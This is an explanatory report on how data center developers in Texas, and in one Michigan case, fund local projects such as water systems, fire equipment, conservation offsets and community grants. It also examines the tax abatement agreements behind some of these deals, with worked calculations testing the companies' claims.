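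Google's $30 million Texas Energy Impact Fund is much larger and reaches residents through other organizations. Google's *We're announcing the first Texas Energy Impact Fund recipients* (2026), posted on May 21, names four of them. The Energy Management Alliance will train energy managers in rural communities and pay for efficiency upgrades in public buildings in Armstrong, Ellis, Haskell and Wilbarger counties. Solar United Neighbors will install solar panels, batteries and heat pumps for low-income households in Ellis County. The Texas Energy Poverty Research Institute will run competitions for ideas that make power cheaper and more reliable in apartment buildings and electric cooperatives. The Houston Advanced Research Center will repair homes around Houston to prepare them for weatherization, and the other three will do the same work in the four counties.

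A homeowner in Haskell would get help from a nonprofit that Google had chosen. The nonprofits know how to do the work, which a county of a few thousand people may not. But it is hard to tell how much of the $30 million each place will get, because the announcement doesn't break it down by organization or county, and part of it will go to Houston. Google may also benefit, since a house that uses less electricity on a hot afternoon leaves more for everyone else on the grid, including data centers.

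### The oil companies did it first

Rural Texas has seen this kind of giving before. Oil and gas companies in West Texas have donated to fire and police stations and held backpack drives before the school year, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Data Centers Spend $340M on Community Projects in Texas to Improve Image* (2026), which republished the Tribune's article. In 2018, a group of energy companies formed the Permian Strategic Partnership and pledged more than $100 million for roads, schools, health care and housing around the oil fields of West Texas and New Mexico.

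Some of the gifts are identical to those from energy companies. In South Texas, Devon Energy and Repsol paid for a Ripken Foundation STEM center at a small school, according to DeWitt County Today's *STEM Center opens at Westhoff Elementary*. A larger group of energy companies funded two more nearby. Those centers were also meant to show students how much the oil and gas sector relies on science and engineering, according to Wilson County News' *New STEM Center opens in Falls City ISD*. Rowan used the same foundation for its center in Lytle, with much the same purpose.

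Oil companies pay more local people than data center companies do. In an oil town, many residents work in the oil fields or have a relative who does, and some landowners collect royalties, so many households already benefit from the industry before a company donates a fire truck. Rowan expects Project Cinco to bring nearly 200 permanent jobs, counting indirect ones. With so few jobs, a data center company probably has to rely more on gifts and the taxes it pays to show residents that they benefit.

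### Running costs and the terms Saline wanted

A one-time gift can leave the recipient with a yearly bill. Ellis County's shelter will need staff, food and veterinary care for as long as it stays open. Radios and fire engines need maintenance and, eventually, replacement. The attorney general considered a smaller case in 1999, when a landowner offered Mason County $50,000 to pave a road that was not in the county's plans. The money would not have covered the whole unpaved stretch or any later upkeep, according to Ezel's *Texas AG Opinion JC-0073*. The county could accept the money, but the attorney general advised it to weigh the needs of the whole road system and treat the donation as only one factor.

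School equipment wears out faster than a road. ECISD's *Cal Ripken, Sr. Foundation*, a paper on the Ripken centers that went to a Texas school board, says the products last about five years and some supplies will run out sooner. The school also has to provide a room or storage space and a teacher to lead the program. So by about 2031, Lytle's schools will have to replace much of what Rowan paid for, ask for another gift, or keep using worn equipment.

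A very small county can struggle to pay even one new employee. If a donated building needed someone full-time, that salary could use up all of the $58,000 to $69,000 that a 3.5 percent rise in property tax would bring a county like Hall.

Communities can save part of a gift to pay for later upkeep. In Saline, a small city near Ann Arbor, Michigan, the developer Related Digital and its partners are building a data center in the neighboring township. On June 1, 2026, the project's team pledged $10 million for the city's recreation center, which is more than 30 years old and needs repairs, including to its pool deck. The mayor, Brian Marl, told The Sun Times News that spending it all would be "inappropriate and irresponsible" (*Data Center Donations Raise Questions Over Who Benefits in Saline Area*, 2026). He wants to put part of it into an endowment, which the city would invest, using the returns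 for upkeep. The center's founders had set aside too little for maintenance, leaving the city with the repairs it now faces.

The yield of an endowment is modest. If Saline saved $2 million of the $10 million and drew 4 percent a year, it would have:

$2,000,000 × 4% = $80,000 a year

That might pay for one or two lifeguards and some repairs. To cover $400,000 a year, the city would have to save the entire gift and spend none of it on repairs.

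Marl also wants the final agreement to state that the city owes the companies nothing in return. The city council would have to approve the terms, and by mid-June it had no agreement to vote on. Residents could cite the clause about owing nothing if the developer later asked the city for a favor, which they can't do with a verbal assurance like the one in Ellis County. Council members could still feel grateful, and the clause would not help people outside the city. Tom Hammond, the supervisor of Saline Township, said the pledge "doesn't sit right with me", because the data center will be in the township but the money will go to the city.

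Jason Sperle, the area's fire chief, listed about $7.55 million of equipment and building needs that Related Digital might pay for. In June, he asked the fire board for permission to keep negotiating with a lawyer involved. Negotiating first lets the board decide who will own the equipment and how it fits the department's long-term plans before accepting any money.

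## Payments for water supply and conservation

Payments for water are harder to judge than a donated fire engine, which is useful whether or not a data center opens nearby. The company may need the same pipes as the town and may draw on the same lake or aquifer. Companies mainly fund either public works, such as pipes and tanks, or conservation projects, counting the water saved against what they use. The value of either depends partly on how much water the data center takes.

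### What closed-loop cooling uses

Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat. Many older data centers remove that heat by evaporating water, which they must keep replacing. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid, so it needs little new water after the first fill. The San Marcos Daily Record explains that in some AI data centers, the liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and carries the heat away.

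A company can accurately call a cooling system closed-loop whether or not the system evaporates water. The loop only moves heat away from the computers, and the heat still has to leave the building. Air-cooled equipment removes it by blowing outdoor air across coils, which evaporates no water. Water-cooled chillers transfer it to a second stream of water, part of which evaporates in a cooling tower.

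The choice between water-cooled and air-cooled equipment can affect water use far more than the first fill does. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, the project's developers say they need 8 million gallons of city water to fill the system, about what a large office uses in a year, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). An estimate in University of Houston slides puts the use of water-cooled chillers at the same campus at 4.9 billion to 7.6 billion gallons a year, at least 600 times the first fill. Air-cooled equipment would avoid almost all of that use.

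The companies' figures for the first fill look realistic. QTS's *Hall County, Texas*, a Q&A page about the Turkey campus, gives about 600,000 gallons for a standard building. The City of Temple says Rowan's campus there would need up to 2 million gallons, and Rowan (2026) lists the campus's power as 300 megawatts. Adjusted for size, the figures for the three projects are almost the same.

| Campus | Power | First fill | First fill per megawatt |
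|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan, Temple | 300 MW | 2 million gallons | 6,700 gallons |
| QTS, Turkey (11 standard buildings) | 1,000 MW, from its grid connection | 6.6 million gallons | 6,600 gallons |
| Stargate, Abilene | 1,200 MW | 8 million gallons | 6,700 gallons |

Data centers use a small share of Texas's water. The University of Houston slides estimate that they used 34 billion gallons for cooling in 2025 and that the power plants supplying them used another 15 billion, a total equal to 0.8 percent of the state's 2020 water demand. For 2030, the slides forecast a share of 0.5 to 2.7 percent, while the Houston Advanced Research Center expected nearly 7 percent, according to KSAT (2025). These statewide percentages don't measure the effect on a town that shares one lake or aquifer with a data center campus.

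### Who pays for a pipe and who keeps it

City of Fort Worth's *Data Centers* describes a typical process for supplying water to a large new customer. The developer first pays for a study of how much water the project will need, how that will affect the city's system and what improvements it will require. The developer then pays the full cost of extending pipes to the site, plus fees for the capacity it uses. The city may contribute if it wants a larger pipe than the developer needs (known as oversizing).

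Once the work passes inspection, the developer usually transfers ownership of pipes in public streets to the city, which repairs them and recovers the cost through water bills. The company pays part of that upkeep as a customer, but a data center that uses little water will have a small bill. A city that takes over a large main built mostly to serve one campus could end up charging its other customers for the repairs.

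The price of a pipe is a poor measure of what a town gains from it. In a hypothetical example, a data center needs a $6 million pipe, but the developer pays $8 million for a larger one that can also serve new neighborhoods. The developer might announce an $8 million investment in the town's water, but it would have had to spend $6 million anyway, so its contribution beyond its own needs is $2 million. If the town had been about to build a separate $5 million pipe for the neighborhoods, it saves $5 million. If it had no such plans, it gains capacity that it may not use for years.

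A resident would need three things to make this calculation for a real project: the pipe's capacity, the most water the data center can take under its contract, and the city's construction plans from before the developer arrived.

Companies can also pay for water projects through a nonprofit. In September 2026 the developer Cipher Digital and the AI companies Fluidstack and Anthropic planned to announce a nonprofit to fix the water system of Colorado City, in West Texas, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Data Center, AI Companies Pay to Upgrade Colorado City's Water System* (2026). A 300-megawatt campus just outside the city limits was due to start delivering computing capacity that week. A nonprofit can hire engineers faster than a small city and keep the money separate from the city's general budget. But a privately funded nonprofit normally doesn't have to meet in public or answer records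 requests as a city does. The city would still have to run whatever the nonprofit builds, unless their agreement provides for upkeep.

### Rowan's $38 million in Temple

Temple's water works are the hardest to divide between the company and the town. Rowan Digital Infrastructure began building in Temple in January 2026 and expects to open in 2027. In August, Williams (2026) reported in *Rowan Digital Infrastructure pursues final planned data center in Temple* that the company had planned six data centers in all.

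On March 5, 2026, months before the $38 million, the council voted 4–0 for a utility service agreement covering the first project. The agreement set limits on water and wastewater and assigned responsibility for infrastructure, according to Govly's machine-written summary of the meeting. KXXV's *Temple City Council approves water service agreement for data center* gives the main terms as a single fill of 2 million gallons and no more than 4,000 gallons a day after that. US 105 FM's *Temple Reaches Water Agreement with Rowan Data Center* puts the fill at 1 to 2 million gallons.

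Those amounts are small for a city of Temple's size. In a letter to residents, Mayor Timothy Davis wrote that the city uses about 18 million gallons on an average day, so a 2-million-gallon fill would equal less than three hours of its use. Davis expects the fill to circulate for 10 to 12 years. The daily limit equals the use of about 17 average Temple homes, and is less than the 7,000 gallons that Davis gives for a typical sit-down restaurant. If each of the six data centers had the same limit, together they could take:

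6 × 4,000 = 24,000 gallons a day, or 0.13 percent of the city's average

The city also holds rights and contracts for more than 43,000 acre-feet of water a year and uses about 20,000. (An acre-foot, enough to cover an acre one foot deep, is about 326,000 gallons.) Those rights don't guarantee that the water will be available, however. One resident told the council in March that February had brought only one day of measurable rain and that Lake Belton was receding. The city's pipes and treatment plants also have to meet demand on the busiest day of the year, which recently reached about 33 million gallons, nearly twice the daily average.

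So it is odd at first sight that a company allowed so little water would put $25 million into a water program in South Temple. Part of the explanation may be fire protection. Hydrants and sprinklers need a large main that can deliver a great deal of water at once, even at a building that uses almost none from day to day. Temple's own growth is probably a bigger reason. The city expects 30,000 more residents within nine years, KXXV reported. At the city's present use per person, about 188 gallons a day counting businesses, they would need:

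30,000 × 188 ≈ 5.6 million gallons a day

That is more than 200 times the limit for all six data centers. If the pipes are large enough to serve that growth, most of their capacity will benefit the town. But a city growing this fast would have needed much of that capacity anyway, so Rowan's money may mainly help by sparing water customers the cost or getting the work done sooner.

The $10 million for aquifer storage and recovery is easier to classify because, according to City Manager Brynn Myers, the project would serve residents and the new data center would not use it. Wells put surplus water underground in wet periods and pump it out in dry ones. Myers said the city could, for example, store water for summer, when people water their lawns and the lake may be low. Unlike a reservoir, an aquifer loses no water to evaporation, but the city has to make sure that the stored water and the water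 already underground don't contaminate each other. Joe Royer, a resident, asked about contamination at council meetings in the summer and fall.

Royer is also the resident who said that Rowan already owed the $25 million. The March agreement's infrastructure terms are consistent with that account but don't prove it. The same is true of further utility agreements for later phases, which the council approved in May, according to Govly's summary of the meeting.

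Residents also objected to the March agreement on technical grounds. At the hearing, one of them said that according to the "fine print" the loop needs extra water once the temperature reaches 84 degrees, and that Temple has more than 200 days a year that warm. US 105 FM attributes the 84-degree threshold to Rowan. Such a threshold would make sense for a system that runs dry in mild weather but wets the incoming air on hot days, since evaporation cools the air before it reaches the coils. According to the station, Rowan replied that the system does not need a continuous, heavy supply of water. That could be true even of a system that uses a lot of water on summer afternoons.

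The 4,000-gallon limit would settle the argument if it covered all the water the data center uses. A presentation to the New Mexico Legislature gives an average of 95 gallons of cooling water for each megawatt-hour of electricity that a data center consumes. A 300-megawatt campus running at full power would then use:

300 MW × 24 hours × 95 gallons = 684,000 gallons a day

At that rate, it would use 4,000 gallons in under nine minutes. A data center that kept all its water use within that daily limit could not rely much on evaporative cooling in any weather. But the mayor's letter describes the limit as applying to domestic use, which normally means toilets, sinks and kitchens, while KXXV and US 105 FM both describe it as applying to daily use in general. If the mayor's wording matches the contract, residents need to know which clause limits cooling water on a hot day.

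Enforcement looks stronger than in many such deals because the city supplies the water. Davis wrote that the city can require a mechanical device that restricts the flow, so it would not have to wait for a violation and then sue. The city will also coordinate the first fill to protect water pressure and fire protection. City staff said in March that they had checked Rowan's numbers for "fluff". Neighbors also worry that the company will ask for more water later, and no limit can fully resolve that concern because a future council could amend the agreement.

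In September, Sarah Royer, a founder of the Facebook group Stop Temple Data Centers, described to the council an alleged ten-year contract for extra cooling water in return for a city well. She said the city would also accept 500,000 gallons of wastewater a day and pay Rowan $4.8 million. The automatic captions from Red Tape Recordings give the extra water as 830 gallons a day, but Royer compared it with a well producing about 800,000, so she may have meant 830,000.

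An extra 830 gallons would be about a fifth of the daily limit, while an extra 830,000 would be more than 200 times the limit and somewhat more than a 300-megawatt campus would use for evaporative cooling by the calculation above. A sealed loop would not produce half a million gallons of wastewater a day either, so the contract may reflect an older design or a user other than the current campus. Royer said a records request about whether the city had ended the contract had gone unanswered for almost two weeks. The contract and the city's answer would show whether the claim is right.

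### QTS's tower in Turkey

Turkey's new water tower raises fewer of these problems because QTS says its campus will not use the town's water. QTS (2026) announced on July 13 that it expects all the campus's water to come from wells on the site or from approved outside sources. If it keeps to that plan, the $3 million tower's full capacity will serve the town.

A tower holds water high enough for gravity to push it through the pipes, which maintains pressure when the power fails and provides a reserve for fighting fires. It does not increase the amount of water the town can get from its wells or suppliers. Because QTS is replacing an aging tower, the main gain is in reliability, unless the new one is also larger. The new tower will need inspection and repainting for decades, and if the town owns it, as towns usually do, the town's water customers will pay for that work. It should need fewer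 repairs than the old one for some years.

Turkey probably could not have bought a tower on its own for a long time, because a town of its size collects so little property tax. There is therefore a good case that the payment was additional, meaning that the town would not have had the benefit without it. The town might eventually have won a state or federal grant, in which case QTS's money brought the tower sooner and left the grant for another town.

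QTS expects an average facility to use about 50,000 gallons a month for kitchens, bathrooms and humidity control. The company says that equals the use of four households, though at Temple's average it would be closer to seven. If each of the 11 buildings used that much, the campus would use about 18,000 gallons a day, or 6.6 million gallons a year. That amount would be negligible for Temple but noticeable for a small Panhandle town.

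QTS has ruled out using the town's supply or local groundwater wells for construction, but for permanent use it is considering wells on the site, with permits, which would draw on local groundwater. Their effect on the town's supply and neighbors' wells would depend on whether they tap the same aquifer, how far apart the wells are and how fast each one pumps. A new water tower would not help a rancher whose well went dry. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that groundwater was already declining in the Panhandle, where droughts are common.

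Building the campus will take much more water than filling it. QTS estimates that moving and packing soil will need about 13 million gallons a month for seven months at the peak:

13,000,000 × 7 = 91,000,000 gallons

That equals nearly 14 years of the finished campus's everyday use. Laying underground utilities would take another 519,000 gallons a month for nine months, and dust control would take about 500,000 gallons a month. QTS will haul in all of this water, which protects Turkey's supply but takes the water from somewhere else. If each truck carried 5,000 gallons, the peak months would also add 2,600 deliveries a month to the roads, or about 87 a day.

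QTS may have taken some of its answers from pages about its other campuses. On the page for Hall County residents, QTS says it will apply for an air permit from the Department of Natural Resources, but Texas has no agency of that name, and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issues such permits. The mistake is a reason to ask for water estimates based on the Turkey design, though it has no bearing on the tower. Such estimates are especially needed because the 600,000-gallon fill figure is for a "standard building".

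QTS also says that its cooling can save about 300 million gallons of water a year compared with traditional methods. This saving does not add to the local supply, and QTS does not present it as an offset.

### Google's fund and its coastal wetlands

Companies use funds and offsets to pay for projects away from their data centers, involving water that other people use. Google's $10 million Texas Water Impact Fund is a grant program for communities where the company wants to build. Ben Townsend, who leads Google's work on infrastructure and sustainability, said the fund invites communities, utilities and water planners to bring a "wish list", according to FOX 26 Houston's *Data centers in Texas*. His examples included water system upgrades, aquifer storage and wetlands in a park. The fund could therefore pay for conservation or for public works like those Rowan is funding in Temple.

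A wish list has the advantage of letting local people choose, rather than the company. But it comes while Google is still considering whether to build, when a town may have reason to welcome the company in order to get the grant. The amount is also modest for a whole state. It would buy three water towers like Turkey's and is 40 percent of what Rowan has promised one part of Temple. Google told the station that it has invested more than $500 million in water infrastructure where it has built data centers. Some of that presumably paid for capacity that its own sites needed.

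Google's water use varies widely between its Texas sites. Its existing data centers in Ellis County use evaporative cooling. The expansion there and the campuses under construction in Haskell, Wilbarger and Armstrong counties will use closed loops cooled by air. Google says this will limit water use at the Haskell and Armstrong campuses to operations such as kitchens. A project that saves water near Midlothian, in Ellis County, would therefore do more to offset Google's use than one near its new campuses.

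Google reports supporting conservation projects on more than 21,000 acres across Texas, including 3,000 acres of restored pine forest in East Texas and sensors that help farmers decide when to irrigate on 9,000 acres in the Trinity and Neches river basins. An irrigation system from the company N-Drip covers another 1,400 acres in the High Plains. These acreage figures cannot be compared with a data center's water use without being converted to gallons.

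The $2.6 million for Texas Water Trade supports a wetlands project that Google expects to deliver about 300 million gallons of fresh water a year to an estuary in southeastern Texas. Estuaries need river water, especially in dry seasons, to keep from becoming too salty for some of their plants and animals, so the project may do a lot of good there.

The payment cannot add to the supply in Haskell or Armstrong County, which lie in other river basins. Ellis County does drain into the Trinity River, which flows toward the coast, but extra water at the mouth of a river doesn't help a town upstream. The payment puts more water in the estuary if a farmer or city would otherwise have used the 300 million gallons, but it changes little if the holder of the water right was already leaving that water in the river.

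Google has promised to replenish more water than its sites consume by 2030. In November 2026, *Google's water stewardship commitments for local communities* (Koley and Townsend, 2026) repeated the goal and pointed to a request for outside information about possible projects. If Google counts the total across its sites, it could meet the goal with large savings in a few convenient places while a drier place gained nothing. Townsend defended the fund to the station partly by saying, "It's encouraging good behavior through example."

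### How an offset percentage works

A water offset is water saved or restored by a project that a company funds, counted against the water it uses. The percentage is:

offset percentage = (water saved per year ÷ water used per year) × 100

The percentage is the amount of water the project saves divided by the amount the company uses, so at 250 percent the project saves two and a half times what the company uses. A company can raise the percentage by saving more water, using less, or leaving some of its use out of the calculation.

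Oracle has published enough numbers to show how much the last of these matters. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Launches Initiative to Save More Water Than It Uses* (2026) describes a data center project in New Mexico and a partnership with Arable, the same company that makes Google's farm sensors in Texas. The work will save about 21 million gallons a year in the watershed that serves the campus. Oracle says that this is more than 20 times what the cooling and power systems need, so those systems must use less than 1.05 million gallons a year:

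21,000,000 ÷ 1,050,000 × 100 = 2,000 percent

Oracle also says the savings exceed all the water the campus will use, including by its workers at peak employment, but doesn't say by how much. That would put the offset above 100 percent. Both figures are based on the same 21 million gallons, but the lower one is more useful to a neighbor who wants to know the project's full effect.

Location can make a percentage meaningless. Suppose that Google's three new campuses in Haskell and Armstrong counties each used 4,000 gallons a day, the limit in Temple. This is only an illustration, since Google's actual use may be quite different. Together they would use 4.38 million gallons a year, and the 300 million gallons for the estuary would come to:

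300,000,000 ÷ 4,380,000 × 100 ≈ 6,850 percent

Google does not make this claim. A resident of Haskell would be no better supplied if it did.

### The 250 percent claim in Medina County

Rowan makes the most specific offset claim of any developer discussed here. In February 2026, its *Local Investment Drives 250% Water Offset at Cinco* (2026) announced a payment by Rowan and the large technology company that will use the campus. The payment, which is separate from Rowan's grants to local groups in Medina County, goes to the Edwards Aquifer Conservancy, a nonprofit that raises funds for the Edwards Aquifer Authority. The authority's conservation program helps farmers pay to replace flood irrigation, which spreads water across a field, with systems such as center pivots, which sprinkle it from a long rotating arm. These systems let farmers grow the same crops with less water.

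Rowan gave the percentage but not the dollar amount or the number of gallons. The investment firm Quinbrook, which owns Rowan, repeats the 250 percent figure in *Rowan Digital Infrastructure*, but that is not independent confirmation. The authority has the expertise to verify the savings, but it also benefits from the donation and regulates the aquifer that supplies the campus, so an outside review would be more convincing.

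An illustration shows how little water the claim might involve. Project Cinco has the same 300 megawatts as Rowan's first project in Temple and also uses closed-loop cooling. If it used Temple's 4,000 gallons a day, that would be 1.46 million gallons a year, and a 250 percent offset would require:

1,460,000 × 2.5 = 3,650,000 gallons a year, or about 11 acre-feet

If a better irrigation system saved half an acre-foot per acre, 22 acres of farmland would be enough, a small part of the land that one ordinary center pivot irrigates. Rowan may well be paying for far more than this, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much farmland the program will reach.

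Whether Rowan's payment led to additional conservation depends on what the farmers would have done without it. The conservation program was already helping farmers with these costs before the payment. If more farmers wanted help than the program could fund, Rowan's money would lead to extra upgrades. If a farmer was going to buy a center pivot anyway, perhaps to save labor, the payment would only make it cheaper. The authority could help show which happened by publishing how many applicants were waiting and how many more it accepted because of the donation.

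The saved water also has to stay in the aquifer. A farmer with a more efficient system might irrigate more land or switch to a crop that needs more water. A farmer who can lease or sell unused pumping rights might transfer them to a city or factory, leaving total pumping unchanged. The surest way to prevent this is a contract that sets aside part of the farmer's right to pump, with a meter on the well to confirm the saving. Quinbrook says the program will reduce withdrawals while maintaining crop production. That is the right goal, but meter records would be needed to show whether the program meets it.

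Rowan's offset is better located than Google's wetlands because, according to Quinbrook, the farmers will save water from the same aquifer that supplies the campus, the Edwards. An aquifer can store water from one season to the next, so the savings don't have to occur on the same days as the use. The season still matters in a drought, when levels fall and every user wants water at once. Most of the farm savings should come in the growing season, which includes the hot months when they are most useful, but a farm would save no water in a year when it planted nothing.

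Time is a weaker point. Quinbrook expects the savings to start in 2027, when the first phase of the campus should open, and to last for ten years. Construction began in 2025, so the savings come too late to balance the water used in the early work. At 250 percent, ten years of savings would cover 25 years of steady use:

10 years × 2.5 = 25 years

If the campus ran for 30 years and nobody renewed the program, the offset would average 83 percent of the campus's water use. It would be well above the campus's use in the first decade and zero in the last two. Equipment that lasted beyond the ten years could keep saving water if the farmer maintained it.

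The largest omission may be the water that power plants use to make the campus's electricity. Many gas, coal and nuclear plants evaporate water for cooling. The New Mexico presentation estimates that the state's data centers use 152 million gallons a year for cooling and another 350 million at power plants. If the presentation's average of 95 gallons of cooling water per megawatt-hour holds for those data centers, the power plants used about 220 gallons per megawatt-hour. The next table assumes only 100 gallons per megawatt-hour at power plants, for a 300-megawatt campus running at full power all year, and keeps the savings at 3.65 million gallons.

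| Water counted as used | Gallons a year | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use at 4,000 gallons a day | 1.46 million | 250 percent |
| Everyday use, plus a 2-million-gallon fill spread over ten years | 1.66 million | 220 percent |
| Both of those, plus water at power plants | 264 million | 1.4 percent |

To offset 250 percent of the last total, Rowan would have to save about 660 million gallons a year. At the same savings of half an acre-foot per acre, that would require improving about 4,000 acres of farmland instead of 22.

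Air-cooled equipment generally needs more electricity than evaporative cooling in hot weather, so a company that saves water on its own site can increase water use at power plants. Those plants may be far from the Edwards Aquifer, in which case savings in Medina County would not help the places that supply the power. Few businesses count the water used to generate their electricity, and Rowan could fairly object to a standard that nobody applies to a hospital or a grocery store. Reporting on-site water use and power plant water use separately, with the location of each, would show the trade-off without blaming the Medina County campus for effects on a river in another part of the state.

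Generating power can use very little water, depending on the source. Wind turbines and solar panels need almost no water to run, and Lancium plans to supply part of the Turkey campus with its own solar power and batteries. Rowan's director of water strategy, Chris Kurtz, said that the Medina program would deliver "real, measurable advances" in caring for water. Rowan could support that claim by publishing how many gallons it expects to use and save each year, and then the meter readings.

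## Agreements that trade tax abatements for local commitments

Rowan made its 250 percent offset claim for Medina County in a news release, which the county cannot enforce. The company's commitments on investment and jobs, however, are in a contract that the commissioners court approved on December 30, 2024, under Chapter 312 of the Texas Tax Code. In return, the county gave up most of its tax on the new campus for ten years.

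### How a Chapter 312 agreement works

The Texas Legislature's *Property Redevelopment and Tax Abatement Act* (Chapter 312) lets a city, county or special district exempt part of a property's value from its own property tax for up to ten years. School districts have not been able to sign such agreements since 2001, so a data center with a county abatement still owes school tax, usually the largest part of the bill.

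Before a county can grant abatements, it must hold a public hearing and adopt guidelines for them. The guidelines last two years, and changing them sooner requires a three-fourths vote of the commissioners court, or four of its five members. The commissioners can still refuse an abatement to a company that meets the guidelines.

The commissioners then designate the site as a reinvestment zone, again after a hearing. The act's criteria include slums and defective sidewalks, but an area also qualifies if the designation is likely to attract major investment that would benefit the property and the local economy. An empty pasture that a data center developer is waiting to buy can meet this test.

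The county must give 30 days' public notice before it votes on the contract itself. One notice from Guadalupe County, northeast of San Antonio, names the property owner and applicant as Palomino Alpha, LLC, and the zone as Palomino Alpha Reinvestment Zone #1. Residents can learn from the notice that a vote is coming, but not who will use the buildings. A simple majority of the commissioners can approve the contract at a regular meeting.

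Section 312.205 of the Tax Code requires the contract to describe the planned improvements, let officials inspect them, and provide for recovering the lost taxes if the owner doesn't build as agreed. The owner must also certify every year that it is complying, and the county may cancel or change the agreement if it isn't. The county and the company can agree to other terms, such as a noise limit.

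The abatement usually starts when the owner certifies that a building or phase is complete. If each phase gets its own ten years, a county may still be giving up tax on the last building long after the first has gone back to paying in full. The cost in any one year is:

tax given up = added taxable value ÷ 100 × tax rate per $100 × abatement percentage

If the owner breaks the agreement, the county can bill it for some or all of the taxes it was excused from paying (known as recapture). The contract determines how much the county can recover and for which failures. Chapter 312 expires on September 1, 2029, unless the legislature renews it.

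### Buying rules that a city could impose for free

Caldwell County, south of Austin, has almost no say over land use. In the Texas Observer's *Data Center Boom Exposes GOP Faultlines over Local Control*, County Judge Hoppy Haden says the county was granting tax abatements as leverage to make data centers follow basic rules. Developers have already bought their land by the time he hears of a project, he says. The county can't impose conditions on them, and they have little reason to agree to any unless they get something in return, such as an abatement. Granting the abatements has angered many of Haden's constituents.

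Haden's list of what the county got in return includes limits on water use, closed-loop cooling, enforceable noise restrictions, shielded lighting and agreements on the use of roads, according to Collins in *Private Deal, Public Questions*. In May 2026, the commissioners approved a Chapter 312 agreement for a data center that Edged Energy is expected to operate near Maxwell, with about $7.3 billion of improvements, My Neighborhood News (2026) reported.

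A city could require much of this through zoning and still charge full tax. Haden wants counties to have a similar power. His draft bill would let them use their subdivision rules to set conditions on water, wastewater and lighting without offering a tax break, but it would not let them reject a project. On May 14, 2026, the commissioners voted unanimously to ask the legislature for more authority, according to Caldwell County's *Commissioners Approve Data Centers Resolution* (2026).

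Haden's role as the county's negotiator became more complicated in July, when he disclosed that he had signed a preliminary agreement to sell his ranch to a group that buys land for data centers. The assistant district attorney who advised the commissioners on abatements had signed a separate agreement for the adjoining ranch and lost his job over it. The district attorney, Fred Weber, said he had no reason to believe anything illegal had happened but objected to how it looked. Haden filed a conflict-of-interest disclosure the day after signing and promised to stay out of every decision about that land. Much of the bargaining is private, so residents have to trust whoever bargains for them, though the land agreements don't affect whether Haden's argument about leverage is correct.

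The agreements themselves provide better evidence against the argument. The advocacy group Public Citizen searched a state database of about 4,100 local development agreements and found 33 for data centers, 20 with cities and 13 with counties. Shelley reports in *Public Citizen Testimony to the Texas House Committee on State Affairs* that these agreements tend to cover jobs, infrastructure spending and payments in place of taxes, and don't usually deal with water, noise or light. They come under Chapters 380 and 381 of the Local Government Code, which allow grants and tax rebates, not Chapter 312, but counties have the same reason to sign them. Public Citizen wants to end local tax breaks, so it has an interest in finding fault with them. Still, if its reading is right, many local governments gave up revenue without asking for the protections that are supposed to justify it.

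Some of the infrastructure spending in these agreements is closer to a loan than a contribution. Shelley describes an agreement in which Temple repays the developer, with 4 percent interest, for 13,000 feet of wastewater main and related works. A company could truthfully call this an investment in the city's sewers, even though the city pays the money back.

An abatement also gives a county no leverage over a company that doesn't need it. In March 2026, Brazoria County's commissioners unanimously refused abatements for a $3.5 billion campus near Sweeny, but the project was still expected to go ahead, according to The Real Deal's *Brazoria County rejects tax break for nearly $4B data center project* (2026). Microsoft has stopped asking for abatements. It has pledged to pay its full share of local property tax and to unwind the abatements it already has, according to Riecher's *Medina County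 terminates 2021 tax deal with Microsoft*. Medina County's commissioners voted unanimously to end the county's agreement, which had excused 80 percent of the tax on the company's first data center in the area.

These cases weaken the claim by Jeff Snowden, the abatement consultant, that he knew of no data center project that had gone through without an abatement. The county collects the full tax from a company like Microsoft, but any conditions that were only in the abatement contract end when the contract does. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the conditions were worth to the people living nearby.

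### Medina County's contract with Rowan

The contract with Rowan Land Resources, a Rowan company, covers 440 acres near Lytle and allows up to ten buildings. The first phase must be worth at least $900 million, and Rowan must keep 40 full-time jobs paying 120 percent of the county's average weekly wage. The abatement applies only to the general county tax, so it doesn't reduce what the campus owes the school district or any other taxing body.

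Riecher's *$2.1 Billion “hyperscaler”* puts the abatement at 80 percent for ten years and the total tax break at $17 million. The next table shows what the county gives up and keeps in a year. The first two rows assume a tax rate of $0.45 per $100, close to Hill County's, since the rate doesn't affect the split between the county and Rowan. The last row is calculated from the $17 million, assuming that is the county tax excused over ten years.

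| Basis | Full county tax per year | Given up (80 percent) | Kept (20 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase at its $900 million minimum | $4.05 million | $3.24 million | $0.81 million |
| Whole campus at $2.1 billion | $9.45 million | $7.56 million | $1.89 million |
| Average implied by the $17 million estimate | $2.13 million | $1.70 million | $0.43 million |

The abatement in the first row would cost the county $32.4 million over ten years, nearly twice the published estimate of $17 million. Medina's actual rate may be lower than $0.45, but falling property values could explain much of the difference, since servers and cooling equipment lose taxable value within a few years. At $0.45, the county would give up $17 million if the property averaged about $472 million over the decade. That figure is a forecast because the county has committed to a percentage, and the cost would rise if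 the owner kept replacing its equipment.

The job requirement is modest for what it costs. Riecher gives the county's average wage as $32,091 a year, so the minimum pay would be:

$32,091 × 120% ≈ $38,500

At $17 million, the county gives up an average of $42,500 a year for each of the 40 jobs, more than the $38,500 minimum pay. Shelley found that minimum pay of $67,000 was common in the agreements Public Citizen read. Rowan will probably pay its technicians well above $38,500 anyway because it has to compete for them, so the minimum may make little difference. The county also gets construction work and the tax it doesn't abate.

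Cost-per-job figures depend on the assumed tax rate. In the testimony, Shelley calculates a cost of $1.6 million per job for a typical data center with 20 jobs, assuming a property that reaches $200 million in value, a full abatement and a tax rate of 2 percent. A Texas county's rate is far lower, and a combined rate of 2 percent would normally include the school district, which can't grant a Chapter 312 abatement. At a county rate of $0.45 per $100, abating taxes on the same property would cost the county $360,000 per job.

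The $900 million is a condition for getting the abatement, so Rowan doesn't breach the contract if it builds nothing. This costs the county little, since a campus that doesn't exist has no tax to abate, and few developers would agree to pay damages for canceling a project two years before it could open. But commissioners who cite the full $2.1 billion are citing a plan that Rowan isn't obligated to carry out. The clause still matters for the later buildings but no longer matters much for the first phase, because Rowan announced the start of construction in August 2025 and repeated the $900 million minimum (Rowan Digital Infrastructure, 2025).

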